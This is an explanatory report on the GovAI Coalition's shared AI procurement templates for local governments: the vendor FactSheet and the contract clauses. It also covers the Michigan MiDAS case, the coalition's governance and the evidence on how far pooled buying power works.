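# The GovAI Coalition's AI procurement standards and contract terms for local government

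## What is the GovAI Coalition, and why do cities set AI purchasing terms together?

The GovAI Coalition is a group of public agencies, most of them American cities and counties, that writes shared documents for buying and managing artificial intelligence (AI). The City of San José, California, founded it in November 2023. Two of its documents deal directly with purchasing. The AI FactSheet is a questionnaire in which a vendor, the company selling an AI system, describes that system. The vendor agreement is a template of AI clauses that an agency can attach to a contract. An agency here is any public body that buys an AI system, such as a city, county, transit authority or state department. The coalition is separate from the think tank GovAI, which began at Yale University in 2016.

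### How an agency buys software

When a city agency needs software, such as a chatbot to answer residents' questions or a system to manage traffic, it usually issues a request for proposals (RFP), according to *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024). The RFP is a public document that states what the agency wants and invites companies to bid by a closing date. Staff compare the bids on cost and technical merit, negotiate final terms with the winner, sign a contract, and monitor the vendor's work until the contract ends or comes up for renewal. If only one company can supply the product, the agency may skip the RFP and make a "sole-source" purchase. It may also skip the RFP in an emergency.

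Another way around the full process is cooperative purchasing, in which several agencies buy under one contract. One of them, often a state, runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and the others "piggyback" on the result. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that most state AI contracts come about this way. Of more than 600 state AI contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, over four in five came through ValuePoint, a program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. Cooperative purchasing saves everyone time, but any terms the first negotiator left out are also missing for each later buyer.

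Negotiators do seem to leave a lot out. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They classed 77% as boilerplate, including indemnification, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. Transparency provisions made up 5.3%, including audit rights, which let a buyer or someone it appoints inspect the vendor's system, records or practices. Fairness and accountability provisions made up 2.4%. These are shares of provisions, not contracts, so most contracts could still contain an audit clause, and one good clause is enough. The sample also covers states, not cities.

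An agency has most of its bargaining power before it signs a contract, because the contracts in EPIC's collection ran for seven years on average and reopening core terms midway is costly and legally complex. An agency may also acquire AI without asking for it, when it renews an older software contract and the vendor has since added AI features to the product.

### The MiDAS case

Michigan's unemployment fraud system shows what can be at stake in such a contract, although it was bought by a state rather than a city and predates the coalition by a decade.

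In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began processing claims and detecting fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), designed by Fast Enterprises. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to replace a 30-year-old mainframe and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and could collect directly from wages and tax refunds. In little more than a year, the amount the agency collected rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million. The old system had required a person to review each accusation, but MiDAS made many accusations without human review. Some of the accused had never received unemployment pay.

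Published error rates for MiDAS differ, mainly because the state looked more than once. An early review found at least 20,000 wrongful accusations and an error rate of 93%, the figure that people still quote most, as in The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). Charette gives the results of a fuller review, covering October 2013 to September 2015. In that period MiDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases by algorithm alone, and 85% of those decisions were wrong, which is about 34,000. Staff had some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong too, adding nearly 10,000. (Kim and Kesari give the number of falsely accused as 34,000 in one place and 40,000 in another; the larger figure may simply be the total of algorithm-only cases, right and wrong together.)

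Kim and Kesari call the 93% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of accusations that were false. In statistics, a false-positive rate would be the share of honest claimants whom the system accused, which was probably much smaller. Many falsely accused people lost homes, cars or wages, and some went bankrupt, writes Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. When they appealed, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The agency stopped purely automated fraud decisions in September 2015. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs.

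Sources differ on how much the state paid for the system. Charette reports that it had spent $44.4 million by the time of the launch. Kim and Kesari put the contract at $47 million in one place and $52 million in another, while Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it* puts payments to Fast Enterprises at more than $51 million since 2011. Renewals may explain part of the difference. The state kept extending the contract year by year even after the scandal, once for $4.28 million, according to Bridge Michigan. In the summer of 2020, Steve Gray, then the agency's director, acknowledged that Michigan was poorly placed to replace its vendor before the latest extension ran out that August. The state has since hired Deloitte to build a successor, at a projected $78 million over ten years.

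According to Kim and Kesari, neither the original contract nor Deloitte's contained meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance. They argue that such clauses could have exposed the error rate before it did so much damage. This is plausible, particularly for independent audits, since anyone who had checked a few hundred accusations by hand would have seen that most were false. But the clauses might not have been enough. Charette describes an agency that defended MiDAS against warnings from its own staff while the system was bringing in money, and an audit right is of little use to an agency that doesn't want to find errors. The case is therefore better evidence that agencies willing to look for errors need these clauses than that the clauses would have prevented the harm in Michigan.

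### From a video call to 900 agencies

San José's problem in 2023 was more mundane. By the GovAI Coalition's own account, city staff had been asking companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to provide the information. The staff raised this with colleagues in other governments, who had the same concerns. Polsky and Doty give an example from an agency they do not name, which was buying AI translation software through competitive bidding. One bidder claimed that its accuracy figure was proprietary and could not be shared, although the agency's whole task was to compare the bidders' systems. (Doty was an AI and privacy analyst for San José and helped to run the coalition, so this is testimony from an interested party, if a well-placed one.)

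San José proposed that the agencies work together, and about 50 of them met on a video call in the first week of November 2023. One reason was leverage, on the idea that a vendor would find it harder to dismiss many customers than one. The other was to share the work, since few towns employ anyone who could draft an AI contract clause from scratch, and most would be drafting roughly the same clause. The City of Tucson, an early member, gave both reasons when it joined, saying that it would get access to talented people at no cost to its citizens and that it hoped to push the software industry toward ethical design.

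Over the next four months, members worked in groups on AI policy, the vendor agreement, incident response, use cases and a registry of vendors. The groups' chairs came from members including San Antonio, San Diego, Long Beach, the Colorado Department of Revenue and TriMet, the transit authority of Portland, Oregon. On March 13, 2024, the coalition went public and released the results. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) introduces each document. They include the FactSheet, the vendor agreement, a template AI policy, a manual for carrying out the policy, a plan for responding when an AI system fails, and a form for describing AI projects so that other agencies can copy them. The coalition also released the Vendor Registry, a collection of completed FactSheets later renamed the AI Registry.

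Membership grew quickly at first, then more slowly. The August 2025 figures come from slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025), and the latest figures come from Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

| Date | Agencies | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 50 | not given |
| March 2024 | over 150 | over 400 |
| August 2025 | over 850 | over 2,500 |
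| April 2026 | over 900 | over 3,000 |

The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* has a public list of "over 600" agencies, well below the figure of 900, and some agencies appear on it twice. Besides cities, the list includes water districts, sheriffs, a mosquito control district, several federal bodies and a few foreign governments. The most likely reason for the gap between the two figures is that there are two ways to join. An official can register as an individual practitioner without any decision by their employer. An agency joins formally only when someone with authority signs a letter, which also gives the agency the right to appear on the public list. The figure of 900 therefore probably counts every agency with at least one person registered, whether or not the agency itself has committed to anything.

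### Who runs it, and where vendors fit in

Only government agencies may vote for the board or sit on it. Agencies that sign the letter get a vote and are publicly listed. Academics and nonprofit groups can attend meetings, take part in research projects and co-chair committees. The board has eight member agencies: six cities (San José, Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego and St. Paul), the Colorado Department of Revenue and TriMet. Khaled Tawfik, San José's chief information officer, chairs the board.

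Companies can also join. They may attend general meetings and most committees, and the coalition encourages them to submit FactSheets, but it excludes them from activities that may involve procurement. In June 2024, for example, the GovAI Coalition (2024) reminded members that its cooperative purchasing committee was closed to the private sector. The coalition says this protects vendors, because taking part could disqualify them from later bids. The rule presumably also protects agencies by keeping vendors from helping to write the terms of sale.

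The work has depended on volunteers. A team of five at San José facilitated the first phase, and working group members gave hundreds of hours on top of their normal jobs. This reliance on volunteers is one reason the San José City Council voted unanimously in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Another reason is funding. According to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight, other foundations had shown interest but were reluctant to give while the coalition remained a government body. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change. Tawfik expected the change to take about nine months, until early 2027, with an interim fiscal sponsor in the meantime.

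The new board will still consist of public officials, but they will serve as individuals, and no city will have a reserved seat. An executive director will handle daily operations. Macasero also reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the nonprofit plans to raise revenue from events, training and private-sector sponsorships. If AI vendors become sponsors, the coalition will be taking money from the companies whose contracts it wants to toughen, and keeping them off one committee would not fully address this concern. A participant at an early public meeting had asked whether anyone would check the coalition's processes for conflicts of interest. The GovAI Coalition replied that it reports its work publicly and that government practitioners lead it, which is somewhat reassuring but does not provide the check the participant asked about.

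### Templates, not rules

The GovAI Coalition cannot fine a vendor, inspect a product or forbid a sale, and it has no power over its own members. Under its joining letter, an agency "retains complete authority to adopt or not adopt" anything the coalition produces and is asked only to credit the coalition for whatever it uses. Because membership alone does not bind an agency or its vendors to the standards, Polsky and Doty overstated the position when they wrote in 2024 that a vendor contracting with a coalition member "will be required to adhere to these standards."

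The vendor agreement is a template that binds a vendor only once it is part of a signed contract. An agency's lawyers, purchasing officers and IT staff first edit it to suit their needs, so two members' versions may differ. The purchasing officer then includes it in the RFP, so that bidders know the terms, and attaches it to the final contract as an addendum, a document that adds to the contract's terms or changes them. The signed clauses bind the vendor only toward that agency and only for that purchase. If the vendor breaks one, the agency has to enforce it, because the coalition is not a party to the contract.

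State law can interfere even earlier, when a city vets vendors. At the start of the coalition's second phase, Portland staff relayed a warning from the city's procurement team that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of the state's rules on transparency and fairness to bidders. The coalition replied that it had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done," and that much depends on what an agency asks and how it gets the information. It invited Portland to bring the problem to its committees. It could do little more, because its templates are optional and cannot override Oregon's procurement law.

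## What do the FactSheet and the vendor agreement ask of a vendor?

The vendor agreement makes parts of a vendor's FactSheet binding and adds duties that last as long as the contract. The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual*, which the coalition distributes as a template, explains when an agency should use the FactSheet. A department that wants an AI system takes its proposal to the agency's chief AI officer, or whoever does that job. This person estimates the risk based on how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. If the risk calls for a full review, the department completes an impact assessment and the vendor completes a FactSheet. When the agency issues a request for proposals, every bidder completes a FactSheet. The agency later publishes the chosen system's FactSheet in an online inventory.

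The manual requires a review for predictive policing and for a translation service on a city's 311 line (the number for non-emergency requests), but not for video recommendations on an agency's YouTube channel. Its successor, the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), still requires a review for new technology purchases that involve AI.

### The FactSheet's questions

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the FactSheet as 23 open-ended questions that rely on voluntary self-disclosure. The current version, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 24 fields, counting the names of the vendor and the product. The extra field is probably the one on data protection, which was missing from an earlier version, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. That version came with an example filled in for a fictitious company, XYZ Technologies,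 which sells software for classifying sounds. Most of the answers come from an IBM sample, and they are instructive partly because some of them are poor.

The form begins with the system's purpose and intended domain. The vendor must list each function separately and describe the configuration options and default settings. A useful answer describes a task narrow enough to test, such as answering residents' questions about parking permits from the city's own web pages, rather than a broad benefit such as "improves citizen engagement." Default settings matter because busy agencies often leave them unchanged.

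The vendor explains what training data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained all the data legally and licensed its use fully. A good answer would name the datasets, their dates and languages, and the licenses. XYZ Technologies names its dataset, Google's AudioSet, but answers the legality question by just restating it as a claim. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be able to make even that claim honestly. The vendor also explains what test data it used to measure performance, and under what conditions. XYZ tested on a held-back portion of the same dataset. This is normal practice, but the results are little evidence of how the software will handle recordings from an agency's own buses or council meetings.

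The questions about the model and its updates are easier to answer well. The vendor describes the type of model, its inputs and outputs, how often it changes, and whether a customer can stay on the old version. XYZ answers that it updates the model annually and that customers who don't want the new version must stop using the system, which an agency would want to know before signing. If the product runs on someone else's large language model, a useful answer would also name that model, since its supplier can change it without consulting the vendor or the agency.

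The vendor chooses its own performance metrics, reports its current scores and explains how the customer can monitor them. XYZ reports an "area under the curve" of 0.968, meaning that the software scores a clip containing a given sound higher than a clip without it about 97% of the time. XYZ also reports a much lower score, 0.357 out of a possible 1, for mean average precision, which penalizes false alarms near the top of the software's list of likely matches. A purchasing officer who saw only the 0.968 would think the product nearly perfect. Because vendors pick their own metrics, an agency should ask for more than one.

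XYZ's answer on bias is one of its better ones. XYZ admits that voice and music dominate the training data and that nobody has evaluated the effect, so a buyer at least knows what to test. The robustness question covers unusual inputs and whether the system learns from decisions that people have overridden. XYZ responds with a table that few city employees could interpret, showing the system's resistance to two kinds of adversarial attack.

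The vendor must also state the conditions in which the system works best and worst, and the errors it can make, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). XYZ says that its software struggles with noisy recordings and with clips containing more than two kinds of sound, which is information someone could act on. Asked how the system explains its predictions, XYZ concedes that it "largely remains a black box." A good answer from a chatbot vendor might be that every reply links to its source page, but that nobody can fully explain the model's choice of words.

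In the newest field, the vendor lists the data protection frameworks it follows and the certifications it holds, such as SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on a company's controls. These show how well a vendor guards data against intruders but not what the vendor itself does with the data, so a company with an excellent SOC 2 report could still train its next product on residents' messages.

An impact questionnaire follows, with six questions on monitoring and human override, the management of bias, studies of bias or accuracy, ways for the agency to report problems, accessibility for people with disabilities, and the vendor's general AI policy. The question about studies is the most valuable, because it is a request for a document that the agency can check. XYZ answers that a third party has done a study and that the results are available on request, so the agency should request them. XYZ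 answers the question about reporting problems by describing a web portal that shows the system's impact on "transit performance." This answer doesn't mention reporting problems and apparently comes from a different product's form. It remained in the coalition's own sample, which suggests that reviewers can easily miss a non-answer.

### The AI Registry and the vendor pledge

A vendor can complete a FactSheet before any purchase and submit it to the AI Registry, where agencies look for products. In the original design, which Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024) presented to members, agencies would also report which products they had used and how well those had worked. These reports could correct a flattering FactSheet, which another question on the form could not do. Only agencies would see the registry's entries, although the earlier FactSheet warned vendors that the coalition might publish their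 answers. The design left open whether a new version of a product needed a new FactSheet.

According to its guide, the GovAI Coalition wanted 100 FactSheets in the registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025 it counted "50+". It had also written a separate FactSheet for service providers. That form could help when a consultant uses AI on behalf of an agency that never bought an AI product, a case the manual raises.

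Vendors joining the registry also made a pledge on the GovAI Coalition's original intake form, *General Vendor Information*, which the coalition has since replaced. They promised to follow the coalition's responsible AI practices, to "complete and maintain" a FactSheet for each system they intended to sell to governments, and to share information proactively. The pledge set no deadline for updates and no penalty for breaking it. Ignoring it may embarrass a company, but an agency would have trouble enforcing it in court. Polsky and Doty call voluntary commitments important but insufficient, and give this as the reason for writing contract clauses too.

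### The vendor agreement, clause by clause

According to Gehami and colleagues, the drafting group wanted to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues." Their January 2024 slides start with risk mitigation as a separate item, then list eleven requirements for contractors that operate AI systems: review, performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, explainability, notice, incident response, process, ongoing monitoring, training and auditing. The coalition's March 2024 guide gives the number as ten. The group probably dropped "review" as a separate item, since the other ten reappear in later wording.

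The coalition revised the agreement in 2025. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a two-year, $460,000 software contract in Washington State, closely follows the agreement's headings. Nine of its clauses have nearly the same names as the coalition's and come in the same order, except that incident response is in the part on risk. Its definition of an AI incident, an alleged harm or near-harm event, matches the one in the coalition's incident response template. Everett very likely started from the coalition's text but may have edited it, so the details in this table are from Everett's contract.

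| Clause | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Performance | Give the city, or an entity working for it, the means to monitor accuracy, including measures such as false positive and false negative rates |
| Algorithmic bias | Provide evidence that it manages bias effectively for the intended setting, and document how |
| Human oversight | Let a person evaluate and override outputs, with the person's decision prevailing |
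| Explainability | Explain clearly how the system produces outputs, including the factors and training data sources |
| Notice | Tell users or data subjects in writing about the AI, if the city requires it |
| Process | Obey laws on access to data and on appeals against decisions |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check regularly for violations of these requirements, correct them and notify the city promptly |
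| Training | Make suitable training available to city staff |
| Auditing | Open relevant processes, services and documents to the city at no extra cost, and keep records for at least seven years after final payment |
| Incident response | Investigate a suspected incident at the city's request and report the findings |
| Remediation | Stop using the AI feature immediately if the city asks; after a 30-day notice, show that it has fixed the problem or confirm that the feature is unsuitable |

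Such a contract requires the vendor to disclose somewhat more than the FactSheet does. The coalition's version requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date, so the promise in the pledge becomes a duty to a particular customer. Everett's clauses add the evidence on bias and the explanation of outputs. They also let the city explain to the public how the system makes decisions, which helps if a vendor later claims that everything about its product is confidential.

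The human oversight clause lets the city override an output but doesn't require anyone to review it before the city acts on it. Much of the harm from Michigan's MiDAS system came from accusations that no person had reviewed, and an override option that nobody used would not have stopped them. An agency that wants human review of each decision has to require it in the contract or in its own procedures.

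The remediation clause is probably the strongest. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, the exhibit that contains all these clauses, lets the city decide "in its sole discretion" that a feature violates the requirements, so the city can demand a repair without proving an error rate. The duty to investigate incidents is more passive because it begins when the city asks. The city therefore depends on its own staff, residents' complaints or the vendor's monitoring to learn that something has gone wrong.

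The auditing clause gives the city access to the information, documents and personnel it needs to confirm that the vendor is complying with the contract. It does not mention outside auditors, although the performance clause includes "an entity working on behalf of City." A town with no machine learning staff would want that phrase in the auditing clause too. The auditing clause also doesn't name source code, the model or the training data, and a vendor could argue that none of these is a "document." If the product runs on another company's model, the audit right probably doesn't cover that company, because it hasn't signed the contract.

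### Agency data and liability

None of the coalition's headings covers what a vendor may do with agency data. The guide puts privacy and cybersecurity outside the agreement's scope and refers agencies to example addenda for each. The FactSheet doesn't ask about data use directly either; its closest questions are how often the vendor adds training data and whether overridden outputs help to calibrate the system. A vendor could answer yes to the second question and present that as a benefit, without saying whose data the system learns from or which other customers benefit.

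The GovAI Coalition's AI clauses neither permit nor forbid a vendor to use government data in marketing, or to train or improve AI models for other customers or for any commercial purpose. Whether a vendor may do so depends on the agency's privacy addendum or, if it has none, on the vendor's own terms. San José's privacy terms for contractors, which are on the same city website as the coalition's templates, fill part of this gap. Outside emergency response, they require a contractor to give people a plain-language notice, available at least in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, listing the personal information it collects, uses and shares. The notice is useful, but requiring it doesn't forbid any use of the data. An agency that wants a prohibition could look at the *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal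 government. The draft bars contractors from all of the uses that the coalition's clauses leave open.

The coalition's headings also omit payment for harm. Everett's exhibit covers it in an indemnification clause, which may well be the city's own addition. Govstream, the vendor, must defend the city and cover its losses when third parties bring claims over a breach of the AI terms, a failure to comply with AI laws, infringement of intellectual property, or anything the vendor does or fails to do in providing the AI services. An agency that used only the coalition's headings would rely on the indemnification clause in its main contract. The contract probably has one, since Kim and Kesari counted indemnification as boilerplate. But a standard clause might cover only injury, property damage and copyright, so it may not cover harm from a chatbot's bad advice.

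### Buying a chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits, fees and trash collection in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. One bidder reports in its FactSheet that the product uses another company's language model and that, in tests on 500 questions per language, it answered 92% correctly in English and 81% in Vietnamese (all figures are invented). The bidder also reports that the chatbot does badly on fees that have changed recently and that staff can correct its answers. This is a good FactSheet because the city can compare it with the other bids and knows to check the Vietnamese answers and keep its fee pages current.

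Six months after launch, the vendor switches to a cheaper model, and accuracy in Vietnamese falls to 65%. If the city has only the FactSheet, it can complain or decline to renew, but the FactSheet's answers were true when the vendor gave them. Had they been false, the city might also have a claim for misrepresentation, depending on state law and on whether the contract incorporated the bid. Under clauses like Everett's, the vendor must give the city the means to see the decline, and the city can have the chatbot switched off that day and give the vendor 30 days to fix it. The clauses also require the vendor to provide staff training, record-keeping and the ability to correct answers, while the FactSheet only described what the vendor offered at the time.

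Even so, no clause makes 65% a breach. The city would have to use its discretion, or argue that the vendor was no longer managing bias effectively for Vietnamese speakers. The duty to keep the FactSheet up to date wouldn't help much, because the vendor could meet it by changing the figure from 81% to 65%.

Suppose the chatbot gives a resident the wrong permit deadline, and the resident pays a $500 fine and sues the city. Under Everett's indemnification clause, the vendor would probably have to defend the case. But if the city refunds the fine to 300 residents who got the same wrong answer, it may have to cover the $150,000 itself, because no third party has brought a claim. The vendor also holds thousands of conversations in which residents mention debts, disabilities or immigration status. The coalition's AI clauses leave the question of whether the vendor may train on these conversations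 to the privacy addendum.

### Does the buyer have to fill in the hard part?

The European Union has comparable model clauses for public buyers of AI, but critics say they leave the difficult technical content to the buyer. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers others. Both contain a 12-step framework for managing risk, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One clause requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the public body to reasonably understand how it works. *Balancing risk with innovation*, a commentary by the law firm RDJ, objects that the parties may misinterpret what counts as sufficient. The EU published an update with an explanatory commentary in March 2025, but Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses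 for AI procurement* found the changes minor and the commentary of little help in applying the clauses.

Much of this also applies to the coalition's agreement, if Everett's wording is a fair guide. Bias must be "effectively managed," the explanation "clear" and the training "appropriate," and the performance clause lists several metrics but sets no minimum scores. The two templates also share some omissions. The European Commission (2023) said an early draft contained no conditions on liability, intellectual property or payment because it was meant to be attached to a contract that already covered them.

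The coalition offers some technical help outside the contract, in a guide to AI metrics that suggests a range of 70% to 100% for precision, the share of a system's positive findings that are correct. MiDAS's fully automated fraud decisions were wrong 85% of the time, a precision of about 15%, so the system would have failed even this rough standard. But 70% would still be far too low for fraud accusations, since three in ten of the accused could be innocent. The same score might be fine for software that suggests which help page to read. No single threshold suits both uses, which is a fair reason to leave numbers out of a general template.

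It is a weaker defense of leaving out a space for the number. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, another law firm's guide, explains that the EU clauses come with annexes in which the parties describe the intended use, data handling and evidence of compliance. The coalition's nearest equivalent is the FactSheet, which has one advantage over a blank annex because the vendor, who knows the product best, has to propose the first figures. An agency could make those figures contractual minimums and specify the test, the languages and how often the vendor must repeat the test. In the chatbot example, one added sentence requiring at least 80% accuracy in each language would have settled whether 65% was a breach.

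Vendors may resist such a sentence. The Open Contracting Partnership's guide *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands about accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small town would also struggle to judge what is realistic for a translation tool or a license plate reader. The coalition could suggest tests and minimums for each common use, so that each government doesn't have to work them out itself.

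## Can pooled buying power get these terms into signed contracts?

The vendor agreement protects an agency only if a vendor signs it, and most vendors have contract terms of their own. The coalition hopes that vendors will accept terms they would refuse from a single agency if hundreds of agencies ask for them. So far there is more evidence that this works for the FactSheet than for the contract clauses.

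### The argument for buying power

In *The Power of the Collective Purse*, Sharma and Adler (2024) argue that a large group of agencies might control enough spending to influence vendors, although no city does alone. State and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice the federal government's $586 billion. A common standard would also save vendors money, because they could answer one questionnaire and review one set of clauses instead of hundreds. Vendors that refused the standard would risk losing many customers, and those that accepted it would in effect join an unofficial list of approved suppliers. Sharma and Adler report that members struggled to get FactSheets from vendors on their own and did better as a group, but give no figures.

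The $1.3 trillion is a poor measure of leverage over AI vendors because it includes everything that governments buy, from asphalt to school buses. Kim and Kesari give a more relevant figure of just over $715 million, the potential value of the contracts held by the top ten vendors among the 621 state AI contracts that EPIC collected. That is less than 0.1% of $1.3 trillion, and it covers several years of spending. It leaves out cities and smaller vendors, but even a total ten times as large would be less than 1%.

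Sharma and Adler compare the coalition to the unions that bargained over AI in the arts in 2023. But a union's members can stop work together, and the coalition's members have no equivalent. They keep separate budgets, choose whether to use the templates, and may buy from a vendor that rejects the templates. An agency that turns such a vendor away bears the whole burden, perhaps a year's delay, but shares the benefit with every other agency. Each member therefore has a reason to let another agency turn the vendor away. A vendor can also accept the clauses in a contract with San José but refuse them in one with a town of 5,000 people.

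The savings argument is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on a boycott, but it applies mainly to the FactSheet. A vendor can write a FactSheet once and send it to every customer, but each customer that gets an audit right or an indemnity exposes the vendor to another possible inspection or lawsuit. Common wording saves the vendor's lawyers some reading but doesn't make a lawsuit cheaper. When agencies edit the template, they reduce that saving because the lawyers have to read each version.

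Sharma and Adler acknowledge that the coalition's power to balance that of large technology companies is an untested assumption. They also say it may be too optimistic to expect vendors to accept costly standards for the sake of efficiency.

### How cities actually buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. They found participants through professional contacts, which skewed the sample toward large cities. Smaller towns probably have less bargaining power than the cities in the study.

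All seven cities had standard contracts for buying technology, with terms such as minimum data security and city ownership of data. Vendors had their own standard contracts, so negotiations often began with two contracts written for opposite purposes. One vendor manager described negotiating over indemnification, including whether the company would cover the city if someone sued the city for bias. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it learned that its contract allowed only five support calls. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but only after the AI system had caused problems.

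Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them. But for many purchases, agencies had no chance to add a clause. City employees could buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, without competitive bids or negotiation, and accept the vendor's terms unchanged. They could also sign up for free tools. One city's IT director had little way of knowing what departments bought below the dollar threshold, while another city reviewed even donated software. Cities that bought through another government's contract often didn't renegotiate it either.

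Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI without formal competition. Their nineteen interviews can't establish what share of AI purchases this is, but the conclusion fits EPIC's finding that most state AI contracts came through one cooperative program.

Three of the cities had set up AI reviews separate from purchasing, which can catch tools that an RFP would never cover, such as a free transcription tool. Reviewers also need the authority to reject purchases. When a vendor told one city that basic performance information was proprietary, the official in charge rejected the purchase, because city policy required a review and that answer was unacceptable under it. Reviewers elsewhere lacked this authority, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

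Employees also described vendors that refused to change contract terms, complete FactSheets or let a city opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Other cities found AI features inside software they couldn't do without, so they had little leverage. The coalition published its templates midway through the interview period, so the study is better evidence of the problem the coalition faced than of its results.

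### The AI Contract Hub

Cooperative purchasing could make pooled buying power more concrete, since several agencies would share one signed contract. The coalition opened its AI Contract Hub in February 2025 with Pavilion, a company that runs a search service for government contracts. *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025) describes a shared collection of contracts that agencies can use to compare terms, find vendors and buy faster. Agencies can copy contract language into their own RFPs or piggyback on a contract directly.

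The three sample contracts on Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* came from other buyers. One is between the Texas Department of Information Resources and Ernst & Young, for AI products and services. Another is between Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative, and Automotus, for automated curb management. The third, between the University of California and Kelly Services, is for temporary IT staff and other professional services, so it is AI purchasing only in a loose sense. The Texas and California contracts had 2026 expiry dates that have now passed.

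Agencies that piggyback on a contract inherit its omissions as well as its good terms. If a state negotiates an audit right and a ban on training with government data, the 40 cities that later use its contract get both without negotiating. If the state forgot the audit right, the vendor can cite those 40 cities as precedent for refusing when the next one asks for it. A joining agency can sometimes add terms in its own addendum if the vendor agrees. The Hub would be more useful for spreading the coalition's standards if it marked which contracts included them.

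The coalition's targets for adoption and joint purchasing were modest. In November 2024, the GovAI Coalition's *Year in review* (2024) listed a 12-month goal of 100 agencies adopting "some part" of its templates and marked it complete. The coalition had over 500 agencies by then, so the target was less than a fifth of them. An agency that copied only the AI policy would count. Another goal was to create a way to connect agencies with similar needs and to link "up to 3" cooperative purchasing agreements on the registry, with no minimum number of agreements.

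By August 2025 the GovAI Coalition was reporting much larger numbers. One slide lists "100+ cooperative purchasing contracts" submitted by members, and another in the same deck lists "50+ contracts in the GovAI Contract Hub". Duplicates, expired contracts or a backlog could explain why the Hub held fewer contracts than members submitted. The coalition did well at collecting contracts, which is easier than getting vendors to sign new terms, but neither figure measures how many contracts members negotiated together or how many include the coalition's clauses.

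### What existing contracts contain

Kim and Kesari's count of provisions in state AI contracts, which the Federation of American Scientists published, gives some idea of how much the coalition would have to change. The last column of this table averages the 3,771 provisions over the 215 contracts.

| Type of provision | Share | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate, including indemnification | 77% | 13.5 |
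| Transparency, including audit rights | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| Remainder | about 12% | 2.2 |

The shares for fairness and accountability amount to about 90 provisions. Even if each were in a different contract, at least 120 of the 215 contracts, more than half, would have had none. The figures for transparency are better, because 200 provisions could in principle cover nearly every contract, though they are more likely concentrated in the better ones.

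The count is somewhat relevant to cities because Utah initiated many of the cooperative agreements that other governments join, but it doesn't measure how often cities obtain such terms. It also doesn't compare contracts from before and after the coalition released its clauses, so it can't establish whether the clauses made a difference.

Kim and Kesari propose that the National Association of State Procurement Officials convene several states to write model AI clauses, which they think would take 12 months. This may work better for the coalition than persuading 900 agencies one at a time. If the state leading a large cooperative contract insisted on the clauses, every agency that joined later would get them by default.

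### Which agencies have adopted what

It is easier to document that agencies have adopted the FactSheet than that they have adopted the clauses, as one would expect, since the FactSheet takes less effort to adopt. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, a form with a March 2025 signature stamp, reproduces the coalition's questions and sample answers. This is evidence that the county uses the FactSheet, but not that it uses the vendor agreement. The county's form omits the coalition's notice to vendors that their answers will go into the shared registry. A vendor could therefore complete the form for Sacramento County without any other agency seeing the answers, and much of the benefit of pooling would be lost.

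San José, which founded the coalition, uses both documents but doesn't require them for every AI purchase. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires the finance department to ask bidders to disclose any use of AI, but the FactSheet and the contract requirements apply only when the city's digital privacy officer asks for them. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening low-risk purchases.

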